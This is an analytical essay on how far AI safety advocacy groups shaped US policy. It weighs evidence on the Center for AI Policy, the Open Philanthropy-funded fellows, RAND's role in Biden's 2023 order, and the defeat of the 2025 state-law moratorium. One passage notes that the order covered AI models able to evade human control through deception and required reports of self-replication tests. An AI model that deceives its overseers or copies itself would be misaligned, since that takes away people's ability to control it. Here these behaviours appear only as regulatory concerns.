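Suppose a clause on safety testing appears in an executive order. Before looking at any documents, a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a certain group mattered, meaning that the clause would have been absent or different without it. She then finds that a White House aide asked the group for wording shortly before the clause appeared. She judges that such a request would turn up with probability 0.6 if the group mattered and 0.2 if it did not, since aides also ask for wording that they never use. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for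 revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

Because of the ratio of 0.6 to 0.2, the group now seems slightly more likely than not to have been a cause, when before it seemed unlikely. Evidence that is about equally likely whether or not the group mattered hardly changes the estimate, however vivid it is. For example, if groups claim credit 90% of the time when they mattered and 80% of the time when they didn't, a group's claim of credit raises the estimate from 0.3 to only about 0.33.

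Failing to find evidence also changes the estimate. If the researcher searches the same emails and finds no request, the probabilities become 0.4 and 0.8, and her estimate falls to about 0.18. This assumes she had access to wherever the request would have been made. For most decisions about AI the relevant emails are private, so finding nothing in public is almost no evidence either way.

The arithmetic can go wrong when people multiply together pieces of evidence that are not independent. A second independent discovery as strong as the first would raise the estimate to 0.79, but a newspaper story based on the aide's account of the same email should add almost nothing. The result also depends on the starting estimate, which is a matter of judgement. Someone who began at 0.1 would end at 0.25 after seeing the email, and someone who began at 0.6 would end at 0.82. A sceptic and an admirer of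 EA-funded groups can therefore reason correctly from the same documents and still disagree about whether the group probably mattered, though they should be able to agree on which further document would change their minds.

### The Center for AI Policy's account of itself

CAIP, a 501(c)(4), opened in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and had ten staff by January 2025. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a small federal office to block a release if the office was not satisfied. By May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left and was spending about $133,000 a month. Green-Lowe publicly appealed for donations, saying that CAIP would otherwise have to shut down within weeks, but the appeal didn't raise enough. According to Longterm Wiki, most of CAIP's work ended around that month.

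The appeal contained an unusually full list of claims, since a group in that position has no reason to hold back its best evidence. CAIP counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, 20 events, 46 media appearances, 122 blog posts and 14 research papers. These figures measure activity and access. CAIP thought they understated its standing, because senior staff and committee lawyers often came back for advice, which they would not do for a group they were merely humouring. This argument is reasonable, since repeat requests are better evidence of standing than first meetings.

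CAIP's strongest claim was that three congressional offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills. One set of changes widened the powers of a safety office, and another protected officials' financial independence. If true, this is direct evidence that CAIP influenced the bills' wording. CAIP would not name the offices because doing so would have broken Washington's rules of discretion, so nobody else could compare the drafts. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe fairly blamed on an exceptionally unproductive Congress, so any influence CAIP had was over texts that never took effect.

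CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in press releases. It was the only organisation listed as an endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. This avoids the usual problem of dividing credit among several endorsers, but the bill already had a sponsor when CAIP endorsed it, and it did not become law.

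Other claims are weaker. CAIP endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican who had pledged to promote AI safety. He later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, in language that partly echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates, but any letter on that subject would probably have used some of the same words. The group also said that it had helped shift media coverage of AI safety from suspicion of wealthy donors to support for its policies. Many other organisations were trying to influence the same journalists over those two years, and AI itself was changing quickly, so it is hard to see how CAIP could have isolated its own contribution.

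Green-Lowe's case to funders depended mostly on future events. He expected Congress to act on AI after a disaster or a serious near miss, and argued that it would then turn to people it already knew who had a bill ready. He thought advocates had wasted such an opportunity in spring 2023, when Congress was alarmed but they had neither a concrete proposal nor the relationships to promote one. He also thought the field had too few advocates relative to researchers, with about three people researching AI governance for each one doing advocacy. A former employee later estimated that direct advocacy received roughly 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or about $20 million a year. The estimate's wide range, from 1% to 15%, reflects how little of this spending is publicly disclosed.

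The argument that a group needs to be ready for a crisis is sensible, but it makes the group nearly impossible to evaluate. If no crisis has come, a funder can't conclude anything from a lack of results. The funder has to judge whether the group's relationships are good from what the group says or from rumours.

CAIP approached Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several other donors without success, and rumours seem to have played a part. According to Green-Lowe, none gave a specific criticism. Some preferred other opportunities, some no longer thought politics was a good way to improve AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor investment. One reader of the appeal replied that this last reason might be a very good one. Large funders usually know things that small donors don't and have little incentive to criticise a grantee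 in public, so a group they have all turned down is more likely than average to have a hidden problem. Some people who had worked with CAIP disagreed and called its staff capable and well connected. One cited a congressional aide who had seen a demonstration of AI risks and called it terrifying.

The former employee, writing after the closure, was more candid than the appeal had been. He thought the simplest answer was that nobody really knew whether CAIP had made a difference. People familiar with the funders had told him that CAIP's own mistakes mattered more than any prejudice against advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members in disagreements over direction. He still believed that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. They worried, among other things, that a weak group's meetings take up the little time congressional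 staff have for AI, leaving less for a better group. He answered that interest tends to grow with exposure, and mentioned Representative Bill Foster, who visited a CAIP event and later attended others on AI safety. Foster is a physicist with a long-standing interest in technology, and might have gone to them anyway.

Small donors had to decide with much less information than the funders. One of them had rated CAIP highly in 2024 and had not reviewed the field since. This donor listed more worries than reasons to give, but donated $10,000 after thinking it over overnight.

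## The 2023 executive order and the funded advisers around it

Reporters were describing other outsiders as having taken over Washington's AI policy while the Center for AI Policy struggled to show that it had any influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for *Fortune*, called the influence covert. President Biden signed a long executive order on AI at the end of October. By December Politico was reporting that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had received Open Philanthropy grants, had helped to write it.

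The allegation combines two claims that rest on different evidence. The first is that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped to start, steered officials' attention towards extreme risks by placing fellows in their offices. The second is that RAND turned its funder's priorities into presidential policy.

### The statement on extinction

The year's best-known piece of advocacy, which involved neither organisation, was a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that CAIS published on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested that a single sentence would win broader agreement than a long letter. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

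Officials took the CAIS statement more seriously than a similar warning two months before. Asher's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (2023) describes a White House briefing where the press secretary laughed when a reporter asked whether "literally everyone on Earth will die". When reporters later asked her about the CAIS statement, she replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be dealt with first. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

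The signatures probably explain some of the change in tone, because a warning is harder to laugh at when it comes from the people building the technology. But the White House had already put Vice President Kamala Harris in charge of its AI work in early May, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The press secretary could also have given the same answer to almost any question about AI that spring. Section 4 of the October order, which covers safety and security, does not mention extinction.

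### Fellows and borrowed staff

Congressional offices are short of people who understand technology. A fellow costs the office little or nothing and already knows the subject, so may soon be writing briefing memos, suggesting hearing questions, commenting on draft bills and advising on which experts to meet. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free labour fits this well, except that the fellow works inside the office and answers to the legislator.

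Horizon presents its fellowship as a remedy for that shortage. The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes placements of one or two years in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks, including RAND. Most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Open Philanthropy provided the first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that it had any say in screening, training or placing the fellows. In remarks reproduced by The New American, a magazine hostile to the network, he acknowledged that Horizon had begun the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

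*DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late 2023, found staffers with Open Philanthropy funding in all three Senate offices that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had chosen to look into AI. One of the three senators was Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, whose two AI staffers had funding from both Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies. Rounds told reporters that the thought of a biological war with weapons developed faster through AI kept him awake at night. He also refused to place significant restrictions on American companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. He shared Open Philanthropy's concern and the industry's policy position, but he could have reached both views without a funded staffer's influence. The article does not trace any provision of a bill to these staffers.

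Fellowships do not appear in lobbying reports because the disclosure law covers people who contact officials on behalf of a client. A fellow works for the senator, so advising the senator is not a lobbying contact, and neither is a foundation's grant to the fellowship. The law also exempts testimony to congressional committees and written answers to an official's request for specific information, which together make up much of a think tank's work for government.

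Federal agencies and the White House can borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, and the home institution usually keeps paying their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such hire. Jason Matheny, who held senior White House jobs from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny had founded CSET, and Open Philanthropy had given it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan was the White House's adviser on AI when Biden signed the 2023 executive order.

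The federal government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay every month, so his link to the donor is looser than it sounds. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them. A clearer case of private money reaching White House staff involved Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, criticised an arrangement in which the venture indirectly paid people working in the White House science office.

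### RAND and the reporting duty

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register (2023). The dispute centred on a reporting duty in Section 4, which applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies developing such models, or planning to, had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to copy the model), how they protected those weights, and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

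Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that rate would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. The White House required these reports under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

RAND had publicly asked for much of this. Matheny had become its chief executive after leaving the White House. In his March testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) asked senators to consider tracking high-performance computing hardware but named no threshold. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, presented to a House committee in June, Matheny (2023) proposed compulsory reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters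 of more than 1,000 AI chips. His colleague Jeff Alstott, another former White House official, made six requests to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) used the 10^26 threshold again, this time for security rules.

Cruz, a Texas Republican who opposed the order, claimed that it "captures all six" of these requests. The two texts don't bear him out.

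| Alstott's request | Nearest provision in Section 4 |
|---|---|
| Reporting, security and customer checks for large computing clusters | Compulsory reports; proposed rules on identifying foreign cloud customers |
| Security requirements for models above 10^26 operations | Companies report their security measures, with no minimum standard |
| Independent assessments, with unsafe models held back | Companies report their own test results; no power to hold a model back |
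| A safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None |
| Customer checks by gene synthesis companies | A framework to encourage such checks |
| Screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length | The same framework, compulsory only for purchases with federal research funds |

Section 4 of the order covers the subjects of five requests, but it is weaker than Alstott's version on each. The biggest gap is in the third row. Alstott compared his proposal to the reviews that aviation regulators carry out before rocket launches, and the order gave the government no control of that kind.

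The shared 10^26 figure is good evidence of a connection, though weaker than a copied sentence would be. Alstott described the threshold as several times larger than any existing AI system. Anyone who wanted a round power of ten that covered the next generation of models but not current ones would have had few numbers to choose from. Neither man's testimony includes the order's separate threshold for biological models, and both measured clusters in chips, whereas the order used operations per second.

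Two unusual details suggest the influence of AI safety research. The models covered by the order included those that could evade human control through deception, and companies had to report any tests they had run for self-replication. Security officials with no interest in that research would have been less likely to think of either. But many people outside RAND had read it too, including some at the AI companies.

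RAND's own statements are the most direct evidence of its role in the order. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny said in the days before the signing that RAND had helped the White House with the drafting. A spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that Alstott and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts are compatible if Matheny's staff did the work and their recommendations included suggested wording. The Daily Beast, which in 2024 blamed "new age ideologues" for American AI policy, had to correct its description of RAND's part.

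RAND very probably influenced the wording of Section 4, and the unpublished drafts would show how much. It is harder to say whether Open Philanthropy's money made the difference. It gave RAND more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity in 2023, and grants of that size pay for a lot of researchers' time. But Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology and national security at the White House, and their former colleagues would presumably have taken their calls without the grants. In his letter, Cruz went further and called the funder "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic. That is wrong, although Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and Matheny had served on the trust that helps to oversee the company.

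### What would have happened anyway

Biden would almost certainly have issued some executive order on AI without RAND. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and his dog and reading AI's bad poetry. According to the account in Fortune (2023), Biden's science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. A second story in Fortune (2023) reported that he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film that opened in July, but Reed said that Biden was alarmed before he saw it. An aide has good reason to describe his president as curious and engaged. Still, in Reed's account, Biden was alarmed by products that anybody could try after ChatGPT's release, and his alarm had little to do with extinction.

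Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 to test new models before release, share information about risks and protect model weights. The reporting duty covered much the same ground, so the order partly turned those promises into reporting requirements. Axios (2023) reported that technology groups praised the order at the signing, and this overlap may be why. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcoming the order's emphasis on testing. The commitments do not explain the 10^26 threshold, but they gave the White House a reason, unrelated to RAND, to ask about testing and weights.

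NIST, the federal standards agency, was already working on AI before Biden's order. Congress told it in 2020 to write a risk management framework for AI, and MeriTalk reported in January 2023 that the final version was due within days. The order asked for a companion to the framework on generative AI, which NIST might well have written unprompted. The order also told officials to build on existing government guidance on gene synthesis. RAND most plausibly contributed to the order's use of computing thresholds to decide who had to report.

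### The complaint about present harms

Other critics objected to what the funded groups left out. More than half a dozen AI and biosecurity researchers told Politico that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed safety, and several said it drew attention away from racial bias, privacy and copyright. Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, pointed out that AI was already sorting people's résumés, though he did not dismiss "existential things". Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, called the extinction scenarios "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Even Lieu, who had signed the CAIS statement, complained that very few of the people who warned him about catastrophe also asked him to regulate facial recognition.

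Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, replied that working on catastrophic risks was not "a dismissal of all other research". He said critics had called Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS had argued in May that societies can manage several risks at once. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, agreed that Washington could address both catastrophic risks and other concerns. But he also called questions about biased facial recognition a "major distraction", which somewhat supports the critics' case.

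The order gives little support to the critics' claim that extinction risk crowded out other issues, because four of its eight guiding principles concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. In Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, Buchanan compared AI policy to a decathlon in which nobody gets to choose the events. The critics have a stronger case on enforcement, because most of the order instructed federal agencies, and the reporting duty was one of the few provisions that bound private companies.

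Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the more specific claim that the funders wanted a licensing regime that would entrench a few large companies, but the order contained no licensing requirement.

Displacement in Congress is harder to test. A test would need something like a count of the hearings and staff hours spent on each subject before and after the fellows arrived, but the critics offered recollections instead, several of them anonymous. Congress had passed no general law on algorithmic bias or facial recognition in the years before 2023 either. At the September hearing where Alstott testified, Senator Mitt Romney said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. Witnesses like Alstott may have frightened him, or the subcommittee may have invited them because its members were already worried.

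### The industry's answer and the repeal

Reports from the time described the safety side as better funded. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that support for AI fellows and staff was "overwhelmingly lopsided" and that technologists who disagreed had no organisations to make their case. This was already changing by December 2023, when Meta and IBM launched a consortium to promote open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. IBM's head of government affairs said that open-source developers suspected "a cabal" of trying to kill their work.

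In 2024 the two companies led a loose lobbying campaign with Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told lawmakers that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

Some lawmakers did become less alarmed. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spoke with IBM and its allies for months, and in April 2024 he called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and described his colleagues as more realistic than before. Lieu, once "freaked out" by frontier AI, now wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. The evidence that lobbying changed their views is of the same kind as the evidence against Horizon's fellows, a period of access followed by agreeable opinions. The timing is also wrong in Lieu's case, because he had told Politico in November 2023,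 before most of the campaign, that he was not sure AI posed threats on that scale. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and could have reached his view without IBM.

RAND researchers warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress did not act. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and just under fifteen months after it was issued, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The repeal is weak evidence that the industry's campaign had worked, because Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders at the same time and the election is enough to explain it.

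Some of the order's effects continued after its repeal. Most of the deadlines in Section 4 fell within 270 days of the signing, well before the repeal, and rescinding an order does not withdraw guidance that agencies have already published. The Trump administration also kept the AI Safety Institute that NIST had set up, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to a client note by the consultancy EY, the centre signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 to examine their models before release.

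A month later Trump signed his own order on reviewing new models. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) links it to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company limited its release. The Congressional Research Service found that some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's.

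The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order but returned to testing before release after a particular model alarmed it, which suggests that officials can reach this policy without a network of funded fellows. It also had a testing office ready because its predecessor had set one up. RAND may deserve some credit for the 2023 order, but it deserves less for that office, since much of NIST's work on AI risk was already under way. Trump's order relies on companies' cooperation and rules out mandatory licensing. The compulsory reports above 10^26 operations, where RAND's influence is easiest to see, have not returned.

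## The defeat of the 2025 ban on state AI laws

After Trump revoked Biden's order, most new rules for American AI companies came from the states. By mid-2025, state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). In May, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it.

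Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Encode AI and other groups concerned with AI safety had campaigned against the ban for weeks, and their success surprised even their sympathisers. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* opens with its writer admitting a mistake, having complained the day before the vote that the movement "keeps losing every single major policy fight".

### How the ban reached the Senate

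The idea appears to have come from Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" on state AI laws in May 2024. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz all requested some form of preemption. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes a tech lobbyist who called the ban a "fluke" and attributed it to Andreessen Horowitz more than to the largest companies. The evidence that industry produced the ban resembles the evidence about RAND and the 2023 order, in that the proposal came first and its funders had an interest in it, but the drafting took place in private.

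The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision on 14 May. It covered state and local laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, with a few exceptions. Later that month the House passed the whole bill by one vote. Some members had not noticed the AI provision. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, wrote on 3 June that she would have voted no if she had known it was in the 940-page bill.

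Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Under the Byrd Rule, every provision in such a bill must have a direct effect on the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether it does. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed this test, so Ted Cruz, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a new version on 5 June that made the ban a condition for receiving part of a new $500 million fund. Vice President JD Vance and Senator John Cornyn were among those who still expected it to fail, but the parliamentarian accepted it on 21 June.

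The new money was to go through an existing $42.5 billion programme for rural broadband. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that his wording put all of that money at risk, and advocacy groups spread the warning. Axios (2025) credits the groups with bringing more scrutiny from the parliamentarian. She reopened her ruling on 26 June, and the revised text made clear that a state would risk its share of the larger fund only if it took some of the new money. The same day, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, wrote a private memo about the problem, which they later published as *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). They thought that the parliamentarian might already have spotted the problem, so their memo is unlikely to have prompted her to reopen the ruling.

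The House text would have bound every state, but the Senate's revision would have let a state keep its AI laws by refusing the money. Obsolete calculated that New York's share of the broadband programme was worth 0.3% of its state budget, while Montana's was worth 22%. New York, whose legislature had just passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier developers, could easily have afforded to refuse. The Senate's budget rules had therefore already weakened the ban a good deal, especially in the states most likely to regulate frontier AI.

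### Who opposed it

| Opponents | Main objection | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| State officials | Congress would take away their powers and put no federal rules in their place | Letters from 40 attorneys general in May, 260 state lawmakers on 3 June and 17 Republican governors in late June |
| Child safety groups | States had acted on deepfakes, chatbots and online abuse when Congress had not | Joint letters, appeals from bereaved parents |
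| Musicians and writers | The ban threatened laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice | Public statements, calls to senators |
| Populist conservatives | An "AI amnesty" for companies they accused of censoring them | Podcasts, calls to senators, messages to the White House |
| Unions and consumer groups | Workers and consumers would lose protections | Letters, petitions |
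| AI safety groups | States could not respond to new risks while Congress did nothing | Coalition letters, legal analysis, advertising |

State officials had reason to oppose the ban without prompting from advocacy groups, because it would reduce their powers. The National Conference of State Legislatures objected on 14 May, the day of the committee vote (NCSL, 2025). Giovanni Capriglione, who wrote Texas's AI law, told Privacy Daily that he had complained directly to Cornyn and to Cruz's staff (*State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate*, 2025). The governors' letter came from Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary.

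ARI and Encode helped these officials act together by organising the state lawmakers' letter with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. MacKenzie reports in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that the signatories were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, from all 50 states. Such an even split suggests that the organisers deliberately balanced the parties, which made it harder for a Republican senator to dismiss the letter as a Democratic project.

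Three days later ARI published *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper on which state laws the ban might cancel. It covered laws on consumer protection, government use of AI, children's safety, transparency and the harms of generative AI. On 26 June ARI held a press conference for Republican state lawmakers. On 28 June Encode AI (2025) announced a letter from more than 140 organisations. It had led the letter with Common Sense Media and two other youth and children's groups.

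Very little of the case against the ban concerned losing control of AI. One exception was an advertising campaign planned by the Alliance for Secure AI, which aimed to remind viewers of conservative channels in Washington that Cruz and other politicians on the right had themselves worried about AI "going rogue" (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who opposed the ban, defended the use of other arguments in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*. He thought that people promoting a bill should give their real reasons for wanting it, but that people fighting a bad one could fairly point out every problem with it, including those that were not their main concern.

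Passing the ban was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has funded, told reporters that it was spending at least $1 million on advertising. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also supported the ban. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the *New York Times* as "far too blunt an instrument".

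### The compromise and its collapse

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47, so opponents of the ban needed four Republican votes if every Democrat voted to remove it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most outspoken Republican critic. On 25 June she wrote to the majority leader, John Thune, asking him to drop the ban, and Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky reportedly signed her letter.

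On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn gave up her plan to remove the provision. She had long been trying to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, and Politico reported that she agreed partly because she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance the bill.

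The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. At 9:55 that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) published an analysis for LawAI explaining why this condition might defeat Blackburn's purpose. The ELVIS Act is aimed at AI tools, so almost all of its burden falls on AI companies. A court could call that disproportionate, and the law would lose its exemption. Their argument depended partly on a comma, which they took as a sign that the condition applied to every kind of law on the list. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal as a simple clarification of which general laws the states could keep.

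By Monday many other groups were raising the same objection as LawAI. Cantwell and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had filed an amendment to remove the ban, and their side collected the criticisms in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. In it, ARI warned of a "loophole" that affected even the ELVIS Act. A coalition of more than 130 organisations argued that laws written for problems with AI "burden AI systems by design". A Senate Commerce Committee document also quoted LawAI's analysis, including the point about the comma.

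Conservative activists also campaigned against the ban. Nguyen reconstructed their day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, an article for The Verge. At 8 am Mike Davis, a lawyer with close ties to Trump's circle, called the podcaster Steve Bannon and told him that the compromise was worse than the original. Davis spent the next hour on Bannon's show urging listeners to call their senators, and Bannon then called Blackburn to promise his audience's support. At about 2 pm a tech industry lobbyist heard that she would try to remove the ban after all. Bannon announced on air at 6 pm that she had changed her mind, and she confirmed it two hours later. At 9 pm she and Cantwell filed their own amendment.

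Davis was also asking Trump's staff to keep the president out of the dispute. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", and supporters of the ban hoped he would endorse it publicly during the night, but he did not. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, joined Blackburn's amendment, which gave it a majority if all the Democrats supported it. The Senate voted shortly after 4 am on 1 July. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

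### Who claimed the victory

Almost all the ban's opponents gave figures for the support behind their campaigns. MacKenzie, in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, listed ARI's coalition of 130 groups, the 260 state lawmakers and more than 25,000 petitions from voters. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, claimed a coalition of over 140 organisations and campaigns that led more than 100,000 people to contact Congress about AI. Issue One, which works on political reform, reported mobilising 60,000 people. Davis told The Verge that 3,000 people had contacted their senators 9,000 times. These figures cannot be added together, because the coalitions shared members and one person may appear in several petitions. Davis's figure is the smallest, but his listeners were mostly Republicans and they were calling on the day Blackburn changed her mind.

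Sanders called the vote a "monumental win for Republican Governors" and thanked Blackburn for leading the fight. Carson, ARI's president, claimed less credit for his group than he might have, saying the ban had threatened so many popular laws that it turned policymakers and advocates across the country against it.

Jason Van Beek, who lobbied against the ban for the Future of Life Institute, told The Verge that events had gone more or less as Davis and Bannon described them. Groups seldom credit others for a success, so his account deserves more weight than the groups' claims about themselves. But Van Beek also had reason to credit conservatives whose help he would want again. Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

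### Three explanations

The case that the AI safety groups were decisive depends mainly on the last 36 hours. Blackburn accepted a deal, and LawAI published a specific objection to it that evening. Other groups took the objection to senators, and she withdrew from the deal the next day. In her statement she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", which fits LawAI's criticism. Transformer concludes that she might not have changed her mind without Encode, ARI, LawAI and their allies.

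There is no evidence that Blackburn's staff learned of the problem from these groups. They could have heard about it from child safety organisations, which had worked with her for years and which TIME (2025) singles out as the loudest critics of the deal. Other possible sources are Tennessee's attorney general, who issued a statement supporting her, and lawyers in the music industry. The clause was short and Blackburn's opponents were looking for faults in it, so somebody else would probably have noticed the problem eventually. The best argument that LawAI made a difference is its speed, because the Senate was about to vote and a warning on Tuesday afternoon would have come too late.

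Bannon's announcement shows that he was talking to Blackburn before she made her decision public. It is weaker evidence that he changed her mind, since he and Davis supplied much of the story themselves. The two accounts may also describe a single chain of influence. At 8 am, less than twelve hours after LawAI's analysis appeared, Davis was already saying that the compromise was worse than the original. If he got this from the analysis or from an advocacy group, the safety groups influenced Blackburn through him. If he got it from reading the compromise text himself, the groups may have been unnecessary. Davis could settle this by showing what he read or received that night.

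It is easier to show that the safety groups organised existing opponents. State lawmakers, attorneys general and child safety groups all had their own reasons to oppose the ban, and some had objected before the safety groups' main letters went out. ARI and Encode collected their signatures, gave them legal arguments and helped them reach Congress at useful moments. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying describes this kind of help being given to legislators, but here much of it went to other advocates. It probably made some difference, because scattered complaints from 260 legislators would have attracted less attention than a single letter with equal numbers from each party.

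The ban might have failed even without AI safety groups. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) attributes its defeat to a split among conservatives. Even Thierer, who had proposed the ban, told the AP that hostility to Big Tech was "the differentiating factor". The Heritage Foundation opposed the ban, and most Republican governors had signed Sanders's letter. These conservatives' distrust of technology companies goes back to arguments over social media and the pandemic, and AI safety groups did not create it.

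The vote count gives this explanation some support. On 30 June Gross (2025), in *Changes made to AI moratorium amid bill's 'vote-a-rama'*, expected Hawley, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to vote against the ban. Paul had already told The Texas Tribune that he would support removing it. Without Blackburn, that makes four Republicans, exactly enough to remove the ban if all four voted that way. But the Republicans who spoke to The Verge believed that morning that they had the votes to keep it, and counted only Hawley and Paul as certain losses. The compromise may have won over Johnson or Moran, or the lobbyists may have miscounted.

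Several documents would help to distinguish between these explanations. Emails and call records from Blackburn's office would show who first raised the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause and whether she was already having doubts. The Republican leaders' private vote count would show whether hers was the deciding vote. Correspondence between the governors' offices would show whether an advocacy group suggested their letter. On the public evidence, the groups very likely made the opposition larger and better organised, and quite possibly helped to turn Blackburn against the deal. They were decisive only if she learned of the flaw from them and the ban would have survived if she had kept supporting the deal, and neither is established.

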